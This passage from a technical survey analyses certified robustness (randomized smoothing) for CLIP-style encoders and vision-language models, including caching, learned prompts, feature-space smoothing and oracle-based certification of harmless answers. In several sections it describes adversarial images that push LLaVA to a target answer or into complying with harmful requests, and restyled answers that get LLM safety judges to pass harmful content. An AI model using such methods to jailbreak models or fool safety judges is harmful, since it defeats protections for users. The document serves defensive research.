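The second version reuses the image embeddings, since they don't depend on the prompts. The first time the procedure certifies an image, it saves the embedding of every noisy copy. For a new set of prompts, it loads these embeddings, takes their dot products with the new prompt embeddings, and counts the votes again. The resulting certificate is identical to the one it would get by running the image encoder again on the same noisy copies.

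With a ResNet-50 encoder and 100,000 copies, caching the embeddings cut the time per image from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds, most of which went to reading them from an external hard drive. The saving grows with the size of the encoder, because the time to read an embedding depends only on its length. The largest encoder tested took 578.5 seconds per image without caching, and caching made it about 1,000 times faster.

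Storing the embeddings can take a lot of space. A ResNet-50 embedding has 1,024 numbers of two bytes each, so the embeddings of 100,000 noisy copies of one image at one noise level take 204.8 megabytes. For 500 images, that is about 100 gigabytes. With 10,000 copies and an encoder that produces 512 numbers, one image would need only about 10 megabytes.

The third version reduces storage by replacing the saved embeddings with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a multivariate Gaussian fitted to them. If the rows of a matrix P are the new prompt embeddings, the class scores follow a Gaussian with mean Pμ and covariance PΣPᵀ. The procedure draws 100,000 sets of scores from this distribution and counts how often each class scores highest. The mean and covariance take up 8.4 megabytes per image. This version was 137 times faster than full certification, compared with 46 times for the cache.

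But this version gives no provable certificate, because the real embeddings may not follow a Gaussian and no one has bounded the difference. Nirala and colleagues describe it as a heuristic. Large radii depend on the rare noisy copies that get a different answer, which is where a fitted curve is least reliable, and they found that the method sometimes overestimated these radii. When they reduced its estimate of p_A by 1%, the radii almost always stayed below the properly sampled ones. The reduction also limits the radius to 2.33σ, compared with a maximum of 3.81σ for 100,000 real votes.

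### Putting the cache behind a denoiser

Nirala and colleagues used no denoiser, but the cache would work equally well behind one. The denoiser receives only the noisy image, so its output doesn't depend on the prompts either. The system would denoise and encode each noisy copy once, save the embedding, and reuse it for every later set of prompts. If c is the cost of loading the embeddings and counting the votes, k sets of prompts cost

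N × (D + M) + k × c

instead of k × N × (D + M).

No published test seems to have timed this combination, but existing measurements allow a rough estimate. Choi and colleagues report about four minutes per image for 10,000 samples with their denoiser and CLIP. Nirala and colleagues' timings for a similar encoder imply that loading and counting 10,000 cached embeddings takes about 0.05 seconds. The first set of prompts would therefore take about four minutes per image, and each later set would be nearly 5,000 times faster. Certifying one image for all 80 ImageNet templates would take about four minutes instead of more than five hours. Using the earlier estimate of $129 per 1,000 images for one-shot denoising, certifying that many images for ten sets of prompts would cost about $130 instead of $1,290, and the cache would take up about 10 gigabytes.

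The cache saves computation only when the same images are certified again. It would greatly help the owner of a photo archive who often adds categories, but not a service that receives a new image with every request. A new noise level, denoiser or image encoder also requires a new cache. An operator who expects to change encoders could store the denoised images instead, which takes about 1.5 gigabytes for 10,000 copies of one image, but this would avoid only the denoising computation.

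When noise is reused, each certificate is valid at a failure probability of α = 0.001 as long as the user wrote the prompts without looking at the cached votes. As with repeated certification, a user who keeps the best of 80 templates has to divide α by 80, and then needs about 1.6 times as many samples to reach the same maximum certifiable radius.

Choi and colleagues got their best results by adapting their system to a fixed list of classes, which prevents this kind of reuse. They generate one synthetic picture for each class, then fine-tune the denoiser and CLIP on these pictures. A new list requires new fine-tuning and new embeddings. For ImageNet, the fine-tuning took about 50 minutes on four A100s. Generating the pictures took about two minutes each on one A100, or about 33 GPU-hours for a thousand classes. The adaptation raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 4.6 points at radius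 0.5 and 3.0 points at radius 1.0. These gains probably do not justify repeating the adaptation for anyone who changes the classes often.

### Learning prompts for noisy images

Prompts can also make CLIP-style models more accurate on noisy images, without a denoiser. Hussein and colleagues developed two ways to do this for medical models. Both leave the image and text encoders unchanged and replace the words around each class name with a few trainable vectors.

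The first method adds noise to 16 labelled images per class and adjusts the prompt vectors until the model labels the noisy images correctly. This took 40 seconds, and the same prompts worked for all noise levels. The second method needs no labels and runs when the system receives an image. It makes 100 noisy copies of the image and updates the prompts in one step to make the model's average prediction over the copies more confident.

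The table gives certified accuracy in percent on slides of colon tissue in nine classes, with 10,000 noise samples per image.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary prompts | 49.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Prompts learned from labelled examples | 67.6 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| Prompts tuned on the test image | 49.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 27.4 |
| Both kinds of learning | 81.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

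The learned prompts work because they are trained on noisy examples. Prompts learned from clean examples certified only 16.4% at radius 0.5. Each certificate takes 1.9 seconds with the learned prompts, compared with 4 minutes 40 seconds with the diffusion denoiser. When a reviewer questioned the comparison, Hussein and colleagues replied that they had put the denoisers in front of the same medical model. The comparison still favours the prompts, since they learned from labelled slides and the diffusion method did not. At radii of 1.0 and above, the prompts certify barely more than the denoiser does.

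The results in the last two rows are higher at large radii, but the standard theorem doesn't support them. The prompts are tuned on the input image, so an attacker who changes the image can also change the classifier, as with a denoiser guided by the original image. The certificate covers only a system that keeps the prompts it tuned on the original image, and a deployed system that receives an altered image doesn't have those prompts.

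With prompts tuned only on the test image, the system classified 30.2% of slides correctly at the noise level used for radius 0.5 and certified 29.0% at that radius, so nearly every correct answer had a large radius. The tuning rewards agreement among the noisy copies whether or not the answer is right, so it would produce large radii for wrong answers too. On chest X-rays, the combined method certified 52.8% at radius 0.5 in a two-class COVID test and 33.4% in a three-class pneumonia test. Guessing would achieve about the same on both tests if the classes were equally common.

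Tuning the prompts separately on each noisy copy would restore the guarantee, because each prediction would then depend only on its own copy, but it would require 10,000 rounds of tuning per certificate. Prompts learned in advance from labelled examples need no tuning during certification. They could also be used with a denoiser and with cached embeddings, since they change only the text side of the model.

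Researchers have continued to study tuning prompts for each image as a practical defence. *SS-TPT* (2026) uses this approach to make vision-language models more robust to attacks and to ordinary changes in the data, and is designed to avoid processing many versions of each image. That goal conflicts with sampling-based certification, which needs thousands of versions.

### Changes to the text and to the meaning

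These certificates assume that the attacker can alter the image but not the prompts. That is reasonable when the operator writes the class list, but not when an attacker can edit the text. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, point out that earlier work, including Nirala and colleagues', effectively treats vision-language models as vision models. They prove that separate certificates for the image and the text do not in general combine into a guarantee against changes to both, and they derive a joint certificate that covers both.

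*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead certifies predictions against changes that the user describes in words. The method uses the similarity between text and image embeddings, and must assume a limit on how misaligned the two can be. According to the paper, its results are not guarantees against arbitrary real-world changes.

Certifying the image embedding itself also avoids a separate certificate for every set of prompts. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP and the newer, similar model SigLIP 2, with a small trained denoiser in front of each encoder.

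## Certifying the image embedding instead of the answer

New prompts require a new certificate for CLIP, but they don't change the image embedding. A proof that small changes to an image cannot change the direction of its embedding much would therefore apply to every list of prompts, and to other tasks that compare embeddings by direction. Xia and colleagues aim to prove this kind of stability with Feature-Space Smoothing.

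They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

### Averaging instead of voting

Noisy copies of an image almost never have identical embeddings, so there is nothing to vote on. Feature-Space Smoothing takes an average instead. Let f(x) be the encoder's embedding of image x, scaled to length 1. The averaged encoder is

F(x) = average of f(x + noise)

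over all Gaussian noise at level σ. The Gaussian robustness score, S, describes how well the embedding withstands that noise:

S = ½ × (1 + average cosine between f(x + noise) and f(x))

It runs from 0 to 1 and does the job that p_A does in ordinary smoothing. If S is 0.95, the noisy embeddings have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean one. For every altered image x′ within an L2 distance ε of x, the theorem gives

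cosine of F(x′) and f(x) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than ε/σ. The bound compares the averaged embedding of the altered image with the ordinary embedding of the original.

Suppose S is 0.95, σ is 0.5 and the attacker can move the image by up to 0.25. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 1.145. Φ(1.145) is 0.874, so the cosine stays above 2 × 0.874 − 1, or about 0.75, and the embedding turns by at most about 41 degrees. Xia and colleagues define the certified radius as the distance at which the guaranteed cosine falls to 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. This radius is σ × (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), which is 0.49 in this example.

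The proof holds the original image fixed and gives every other input a score of ½ × (1 + c), where c is the cosine similarity between that input's embedding and f(x). This score lies between 0 and 1, so the worst-case argument for vote shares also applies to it. Moving the image by ε can lower the average score from S to Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) at worst.

The bound on the average score also gives a bound for the average embedding, F(x′). The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product, and the average of many dot products with f(x) equals the dot product of the average vector with f(x). The dot product of F(x′) and f(x) is therefore at least 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1. To get the cosine, we divide this dot product by the length of F(x′). An average of unit vectors has a length of at most 1, so the division cannot reduce a positive value.

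The proof's worst case is an encoder that maps each noisy copy to either the original embedding or its exact opposite. Real encoders behave very differently, so the true cosine is usually well above the bound.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) is an older method that handles many kinds of output, including images and sets of pixels. It returns the approximate centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and bounds how far an attacker can move that centre. A few outliers hardly affect the centre, though they can shift an average. Kumar and Goldstein also mention earlier work that had bounded how fast an average of bounded vectors can change, so Xia and colleagues' main additions are the cosine bound and a way to get useful values from it.

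### The added modules

Ordinary encoders have low robustness scores because noise greatly changes their embeddings. Xia and colleagues keep the encoder frozen and add one small network before it and another after it.

The first network is a denoiser with about 10 million parameters, far smaller than the usual ImageNet diffusion model. It learns to reproduce the clean image and to make the encoder's embedding of the denoised image match the clean embedding. The second network, the mapper, takes the embedding and the noise level and adds a correction to the embedding. It learns to move the embedding towards the clean one, preserve the mean and spread of each coordinate, and change nothing when there is no noise. The last two objectives are included because whatever uses the embeddings was built for ordinary ones.

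Neither network needs labelled images. But training them this way requires access to the encoder's internals, and each encoder needs its own pair.

The training images were 5,000 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, and the test images were 2,500 others from the same classes, with 10,000 noise samples per test image. The table shows the percentage of test images whose embedding is certified to keep a cosine of at least 0.5, at σ = 0.5. EVA-CLIP is another CLIP-type encoder.

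| Encoder | Radius 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 |
| CLIP with modules | 99.5 | 94.3 | 37.2 | 0.8 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 51.8 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 with modules | 99.7 | 98.1 | 56.4 | 2.3 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| EVA-CLIP with modules | 90.9 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 0 | 0.363 |

Nearly all of the certified robustness comes from the modules. At σ = 0.25, the average radii with modules were smaller, between 0.248 and 0.304. The training and test images come from the same 50 classes, so these results don't show how well the modules would work on satellite pictures or scanned pages.

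### Two gaps between the proof and the radii

Like p_A, S has to be estimated, but the radii are calculated from the plain average over 10,000 samples, without subtracting a margin for sampling error. They are therefore estimates of what the theorem would certify and lack the 99.9% confidence of an ordinary smoothing certificate.

The correction would be modest for the embeddings in the table. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, requires subtracting 0.019 from S at a failure probability of 0.001. An image at CLIP's average radius of 0.455 has an S of about 0.94, and the subtraction would reduce its radius to about 0.38. A bound that accounts for how little the scores vary could reduce the loss in radius to about 0.01.

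The mapper causes a different problem. The proof needs every embedding to have length 1, but the mapper adds a correction that can change the length. Xia and colleagues state that the theorem still holds with the modules in place, yet their formulas don't rescale the result to length 1. Without that step, one noisy copy with a very long embedding in the wrong direction could dominate the average, even though it contributes only one of the 10,000 scores in S. Rescaling each corrected embedding before averaging would fix this. If their code already does so, the proof applies as written.

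### Certified classification

An embedding is useful as input to later steps, so Xia and colleagues also certified two kinds of prediction. The first was classification into the 50 ImageNet classes, using a trained output layer, or head, after the encoder. They compared averaging with an ordinary majority vote using the same modules. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at σ = 0.5.

| Encoder and method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
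|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, averaging | 86.7 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| CLIP, voting | 86.8 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| SigLIP 2, averaging | 91.3 | 85.6 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 64.0 |
| SigLIP 2, voting | 91.3 | 86.2 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 67.6 |
| EVA-CLIP, averaging | 86.4 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 57.3 |
| EVA-CLIP, voting | 86.4 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 54.5 |

The two methods are about equally good, though the comparison slightly favours averaging because only the voting radii include a margin for sampling error. The figures cover only 50 classes, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet results for a thousand classes.

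That margin matters more here than for the embeddings, because a large radius requires an S very close to 1. Suppose the class vectors are at right angles, so the head's answer is safe while the cosine stays above 0.71. At σ = 0.5, a measured S of 0.999 would then give a radius of 1.02. Subtracting Hoeffding's margin reduces the radius to 0.50, and even a bound that uses the small spread of the scores gives only about 0.8. The averaging results at radius 1.0 are therefore probably much too high.

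These radii are also too large to follow from the stability of the embeddings. At radius 0.75, only 0.8% of the CLIP embeddings are certified to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, but 63.6% of the images have a certified class. The theorem applies to any output that can be scaled to a vector of length 1, and the class certificates seem to apply it to the trained head's output. A head trained to separate 50 classes gives nearly the same output for most noisy copies of an image, even when their embeddings differ. But such a certificate covers only one head and one task, so it loses the main advantage of certifying the embedding.

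### Why retrieval is harder

The second test was image–text retrieval on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Given a photograph, the system returns the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's, without a head trained for the task. At σ = 0.25, SigLIP 2 has 67.7% accuracy without an attack and 27.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.125.

The difficulty comes from how close the boundary between two captions lies to the image embedding. Let a₁ be the image's cosine with the winning caption, a₂ its cosine with a rival, and r the cosine between the two captions. The closest direction in which the two captions tie has a cosine with the image embedding of

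γ = √(1 − (a₁ − a₂)² / (2(1 − r)))

The retrieved caption is safe only while the guaranteed cosine stays above γ for every rival.

A trained head can place its class vectors far apart. If they are at right angles and the output points straight at the correct one, then a₁ is 1, a₂ and r are 0, and γ is 0.71, so the output can turn by 45 degrees before the answer changes. With captions, a much smaller turn can change the answer. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 with two captions that describe similar scenes and have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. Then γ is 0.998, and a turn of less than four degrees can make the second caption the closer match. Certifying any radius would require an S above 0.999, but SigLIP 2's average radius on the ImageNet photographs at this noise level implies a typical S of about 0.97.

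A guaranteed cosine of 0.75 hardly restricts an individual caption's score. If the original image has a cosine of 0.30 with its caption, the altered image's averaged embedding could have any cosine with that caption from −0.41 to 0.86.

By this calculation, even 27.3% is surprisingly high. With S at 0.97 and σ at 0.25, the guaranteed cosine at radius 0.125 is 0.83. This guarantee is enough to decide between two captions with orthogonal embeddings only if the image's cosines with them differ by about 0.78, and CLIP-style encoders seldom give even a correct caption a cosine that large. In another retrieval result, 16.0% of images are certified at radius 0.5, even though at the same noise level none of the encoders could certify a cosine of 0.5 at that radius for any measurable share of the ImageNet photographs.

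The retrieval test used different images, from COCO, but that alone is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The certificates may again cover something computed from the embedding, such as a list of caption scores. A scaling error is also possible, because one version of the paper omits the factor σ from the retrieval radius, which would make every radius four times too large at σ = 0.25. Until someone settles this, the retrieval figures are weak evidence that a certificate for the embedding can protect a zero-shot task.

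Storing the noisy embeddings, as Nirala and colleagues do, also lets one batch of noise serve many sets of prompts. The embeddings take far more space than a single S, but they keep information that S discards. If 99% of an image's noisy embeddings are closest to the same caption, a vote certifies a radius of about 2.3σ before the allowance for sampling error, even when S is too low to certify anything. S has one statistical advantage over the vote, because its estimate doesn't involve the prompts. A single failure probability would therefore cover every list of prompts a user might try, including lists written after looking at the results.

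### From 10,000 samples to eight

Xia and colleagues also put their method into LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model that passes CLIP's image features to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Averaging suits this design because it happens before the language model, which then runs only once. If D is the cost of one pass through the denoiser, E that of one pass through the encoder and mapper, and L that of generating the answer, n noise samples cost

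n × (D + E) + L

Voting on finished answers would cost n × (D + E + L).

The deployed system averages eight samples. On an RTX A6000, captioning an image took 0.53 seconds with one noise sample, 0.89 seconds with eight, and 4.04 seconds with 64. Each additional sample adds about 0.06 seconds, so 10,000 samples would take roughly nine minutes.

A small denoiser accounts for part of this speed. An earlier version of the paper compared a fine-tuned ImageNet diffusion model with a network less than a tenth its size (43.7 million parameters), running each in front of LLaVA on an RTX 4090. With eight samples, processing took 1.12 seconds per image with the diffusion model and 0.49 with the smaller network. Under the same attack, LLaVA classified 89.6% of images correctly with the diffusion model and 87.8% with the smaller network. The comparison did not include certified radii.

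The theorem concerns the exact average over all possible noise, and an average of eight samples can differ from it. If the exact average has a length of 0.9, an eight-sample average is typically off by about 0.15, which turns the embedding by up to about ten degrees. But a guarantee also has to cover unlucky draws. At a failure probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality requires subtracting a margin of 1.31 from the guaranteed dot product, which can never exceed 1, so no guarantee remains. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 1,400 samples, or well over a minute per image.

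Drawing 10,000 samples once to certify the original image doesn't close this gap, because the system averages only eight noisy copies of the attacker's image when it arrives later. A voting classifier faces a similar problem with a hundred votes, but it can abstain when the result is unclear, while this system always passes its average to the language model.

Kumar and Goldstein's certificate accounts for sampling error. It covers a centre computed from a finite number of outputs and holds with 99% confidence. Their procedure abstains if the sample is too small to locate the centre reliably. With their settings and only eight samples, it would always abstain.

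### Measured robustness in LLaVA

The attacks on LLaVA could change every pixel value by up to 16/255. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this change can have an L2 norm of about 24, which is about 90 times CLIP's average certified radius at the noise level used. The results therefore measure robustness only to the particular attacks tested, and are not certified.

In the classification test, LLaVA had to choose from a list of eleven animals, and the attacker tried to make it answer "shark", which was never correct. The table gives accuracy in percent under three published attacks. FARE and TeCoA are versions of the CLIP encoder that other researchers trained on adversarial examples.

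| Encoder in LLaVA | M-Attack | FOA | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 84.8 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| FARE | 55.4 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| FARE, smoothed | 75.6 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| TeCoA | 67.4 | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 70.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 |

For M-Attack, the paper reports 89.8% in its text but 84.8% in its tables. With the ordinary encoder, smoothing cut the share of "shark" answers from about 80% to 0.2%. Most of the benefit came from adding noise and averaging, since accuracy was already 66% to 70% without the denoiser and mapper. On unattacked images in a question-answering test, the smoothed system scored 54.0%, the same as LLaVA without a defence, while FARE scored 49.0% and TeCoA 38.0%. When the attacker could change pixels by 32/255, the smoothed system's classification accuracy under FOA fell to 35.2%.

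A stronger attack might do more damage at 16/255 too. Xia and colleagues tested two attacks on the smoothed embeddings at σ = 0.5, with full access to the denoiser, mapper and encoder. Against changes with an L2 norm of 8, 79.8% of the CLIP embeddings kept a cosine above 0.5 under the first attack, PGD. Under APGD, which adjusts its step size, only 5.4% did at the same norm, and 0.6% at a norm of 16. The measured strength of a defence can therefore depend heavily on the choice of attack, although these figures are not directly comparable with the LLaVA results, because those attacks had a different aim and limited the change to each pixel. For small changes, the defence looks much stronger than its certificate. At a norm of 1.0, every CLIP embedding kept a cosine above 0.5 under both attacks, though the theorem could certify almost none of them at that radius.

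The LLaVA results also show that the cosine is a poor predictor of whether the answer stays correct. Under FOA, TeCoA's embeddings had an average cosine of 0.626 with their clean versions, and LLaVA answered 29.0% of the questions correctly. With the smoothed ordinary encoder, the cosine was slightly lower, at 0.600, but LLaVA answered 87.2% correctly. Xia and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which shifts the embeddings away from the ones the language model was trained on. No known threshold on the cosine guarantees that the language model will give the same answer, and Xia and colleagues list open-ended generation among the cases their certificates may not cover.

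The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that certification is best suited to individual perception components, and that it remains difficult to certify how a model combines image and text, generates its answer and follows instructions.

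## Certifying the answers of vision-language models

A certificate for an image embedding doesn't cover the text a vision-language model (VLM) generates, because nobody knows how far the embedding can rotate before the answer changes. The alternative is to treat the whole VLM, with a fixed prompt, as the base classifier and take a vote over its finished answers. The theorem still applies even though VLMs usually choose their words partly at random.

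However, a plain vote on text nearly always fails. If every distinct answer is its own class, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) and answers of up to 20 tokens give about 10⁹⁰ classes. A model might write "A brown dog is running on the beach" for one noisy copy of a photograph and "The picture shows a brown dog running along a beach" for the next. These answers mean the same thing but count as votes for different classes. Few long answers repeat word for word, so none gets near half the votes, and the procedure abstains even if the meaning never changes.

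### Sorting answers into classes

Seferis and colleagues make voting possible again by adding an oracle, a second model that sorts the VLM's answers into a few classes. They describe three versions.

For content moderation, the oracle labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the smoothed system outputs a label instead of text. This suits cases where the VLM refuses a harmful request and should keep refusing no matter how an attacker changes the image.

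A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. If it can only choose from a fixed list of commands, such as "base-forward" and "gripper-open", each command is already a class, and the oracle only has to correct typing errors.

For general questions, the oracle groups answers by meaning. It compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group, then adds a vote to the matching group or starts a new group if none matches. At the end, it returns the representative of the largest group.

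Grouping answers by meaning leaves a gap in the proof. The theorem requires a base classifier that is fixed before sampling, but these groups depend on the samples. They can also depend on the order of the answers, because an oracle may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. One repair would be to choose a single reference answer from a small first batch, then check only whether each answer in a fresh batch means the same as the reference. The usual confidence bound would apply to this check, and each answer would need one comparison instead of one per group.

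Some tasks need no oracle. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM to answer questions about medical scans by writing out its reasoning, then its final answer between markers. The smoothing procedure extracts and counts only the final answers. Such a certificate covers the final answer but not the reasoning, which could differ on every noisy copy. Pramana and colleagues report no certified radii and say the procedure still takes a lot of computation for large VLMs.

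### When the oracle makes mistakes

Part of the guarantee holds even if the oracle is inaccurate, because the VLM and the oracle together form one base classifier and the theorem applies to whatever labels it outputs. If the oracle labels most of the VLM's answers to noisy copies of an image harmless, with a certified radius of 0.5, it would still label most answers harmless after any change to the image smaller than 0.5. Concluding that most answers really are harmless also requires the oracle to be accurate.

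Seferis and colleagues derive a correction to support that claim. Let p be the true share of harmless answers and q the share that the oracle labels harmless. Suppose the oracle mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, e. Then q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and solving for p gives

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

To get a certificate, they replace q with its Clopper–Pearson lower bound. They also prove that if e is unknown but below one half, and the bound on q is above one half, then q is a lower bound on p. This is because equal error rates move the observed share towards one half, so the true share must be further from one half.

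The algebra is right, but the correction is risky to use because the formula requires the oracle's exact error rate, while the paper describes e as a bound on that rate. For q above one half, the result rises with e, so entering an upper bound gives a value of p that is too high. If q is 0.9 and the true error rate is 2%, p is 0.917, which gives a radius of 0.69 at σ = 0.5. Entering 5% to be safe gives 0.944 and a radius of 0.80. If q is 0.99, entering 5% gives an impossible probability of 1.04.

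The assumption of equal error rates matters even more. Let a be the share of harmful answers that the oracle passes as harmless, and b the share of harmless answers that it flags as harmful. The general formula is

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the oracle never flags a harmless answer but passes 30% of the harmful ones, and q is 0.6, then p is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Most answers are then harmful, but the oracle labels most answers harmless, and 0.6 would count as a safe bound under the theorem for unknown error rates. For an oracle that does better than chance, q is a safe bound only when q is at least a/(a + b). This threshold is one half when the error rates are equal, which is why the proof works in that case.

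A safer correction assumes that the oracle raises no false alarms and uses an upper bound on a:

p ≥ (q − a) / (1 − a)

This value falls as a rises, so overestimating the oracle's errors makes the certificate more conservative. The table compares the two corrections at σ = 0.5, where q is already a lower bound.

| Share labelled harmless, q | Radius for the label | Safer correction, a = 10% | Safer correction, a = 30% | Equal-error formula, e = 10% |
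|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 | none | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.53 | unlimited |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.09 | impossible (p = 1.11) |

The safer correction reduces the radius only slightly when nearly all answers get the same label. For example, even if an oracle misses 30% of harmful answers, when it labels 99% of all answers harmless, at most 1.4% of all answers can be harmful.

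### How often language models misjudge harm

Comparisons with human labels show that judges, the language models that researchers use to label answers, vary widely in the balance between passing harmful answers and flagging harmless ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), people labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had passed 3 of the 186 harmful answers (1.6%) and flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones (14%). With this judge, q would be a safe bound on average.

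The figures in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) imply that its judge mislabelled roughly 13% of harmful answers and roughly 13% of harmless ones, which is close to the equal error rates that Seferis and colleagues assume. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 answers. Its other figures imply that about 196 of these were harmful and 74 harmless, so the false negative rate is higher because there were more harmful answers, not because the judge leaned towards passing harm.

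*UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' answers respect human rights, finds that three other judges missed more violations than they wrongly reported in every configuration. One of them, Fanar, had about 14 misses for every false alarm with one prompt and 20 with another. If harmful and harmless answers were equally common, a ratio of 14 to 1 would make q a safe bound only above 0.93.

An average error rate also doesn't measure the reliability of a single certificate. All 10,000 answers respond to the same prompt and resemble each other, so an oracle that misjudges one of them may misjudge most. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. An oracle could pass 5% of harmful answers across a benchmark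 but all the harmful answers to one question about investments. The procedure would then find q = 1 and certify the answers as harmless, however many noisy copies it used.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Know Thy Judge*, that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on average, the judges were only slightly better than chance at evaluating models under attack. Attacks often produce distorted text that differs from the harmful answers on which developers check their judges. Strong image noise may also distort a VLM's answers, so an oracle's error rate on ordinary answers may not hold for answers to noisy copies of an image.

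Seferis and colleagues expect the oracle to be nearly perfect, but they don't report a measured error rate for the model they use, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They give the model only the VLM's answer and prompt it to output "true" if the answer is harmful and "false" if it is not. The oracle therefore can't detect an answer that is harmful only in combination with the question or the image, such as "Yes, that dose is fine."

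For an important prompt, people could replace the oracle by reading the answers to 100 noisy copies themselves. If they find every answer harmless, the ordinary confidence bound gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5, with no assumption about a language model's accuracy. Reading 100 short answers might take an hour, which is practical for a few test cases but not for live queries.

### A harmless majority can include many harmful answers

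Even with a perfect oracle, the certificate guarantees only that more than half of the noisy answers are harmless. Suppose 99% are harmless on the original image, which gives a radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5. If an attacker moves the image by 1.0, the guaranteed share falls to 63%. A system that adds noise once and returns the answer could give a harmful one 37% of the time without violating the certificate. Near the edge of the radius, it could do so almost half the time.

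The system therefore has to take the vote whenever it answers a query, and return an answer only from the winning class. It must also choose among those answers, because the certificate covers only the label, not the text. If it picks at random among the answers labelled harmless, the oracle's errors matter again. When 37% of the answers are harmful and the oracle misses a tenth of those, about one in 18 of the answers labelled harmless is in fact harmful.

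An attacker may be able to raise that share. Eiras and colleagues report that altering the text of harmful answers made some judges pass 100% of them. If a change to the image could make the VLM write such text, a randomly chosen passed answer would be harmful 37% of the time. When most of the answers are refusals, the system could avoid this by returning a fixed refusal. For other questions, it could return the answer with the most common meaning.

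A stricter threshold can protect single draws. Delattre and colleagues give the radius within which the share of a label stays above any chosen level τ:

R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Setting τ to one half gives the ordinary radius. If all 10,000 sampled answers are harmless at σ = 0.5, the share of harmless answers stays above 50% within a radius of 1.60, above 90% within 0.96, above 99% within 0.44 and above 99.9% within 0.05. An operator who wants any single draw to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful can therefore certify only a very small radius with this many samples.

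### The test on LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6. They used 40 harmful prompts published by Qi and colleagues, including requests for bank robbery instructions and a post explaining why the earth is flat. Qi and colleagues had shown that a specially altered image could make a VLM comply with such requests, even when the image was unrelated to them. The smoothing test used σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, with up to 10,000 noisy copies of the image per prompt.

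Averaged over the prompts, the certified radius with 100 samples was about half the radius with 10,000 and about 60% of the radius with 1,000. Certified accuracy, which here means the share of prompts with a certified harmless majority, was about 15% lower with 80 to 100 samples than with 10,000. The average radius at the largest sample size was similar to those of image classifiers. One of the four prompts shown individually could not be certified as harmless, because LLaVA mostly complied with the harmful request even without an attack.

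The ratios between the radii agree with the 1/√n law for average radii, but they are weak evidence for it. If LLaVA refused on every noisy copy, the ceiling on the radius from a unanimous vote would give ratios of 47% and 61%, almost exactly the measured values. The pattern also held at σ = 0.25 and 1.0, with pictures that matched the topics of the prompts, and with Llama 3.2, an 11-billion-parameter VLM. Llama's votes were even closer to unanimous, which the paper attributes to Llama's stronger safety training.

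This is a favourable test for smoothing, because the correct response doesn't depend on the image. A VLM can refuse to explain how to rob a bank without recognising anything in the picture, so noise destroys no information it needs. This probably explains why Seferis and colleagues got useful radii without a denoiser, at a noise level where CLIP without one recognises almost nothing. A model that always answered "I can't make out the image" would get the largest possible radius for harmlessness, so the results don't show that a VLM could count objects, read a label or describe a scene consistently under the same noise.

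### How long it takes, and what a denoiser would add

Generating text takes more computation than classifying an image, but a GPU can produce answers for many noisy copies at once. On four A100s, certification took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 samples, almost the same time as generating a single answer. It took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 samples would take a little over six minutes.

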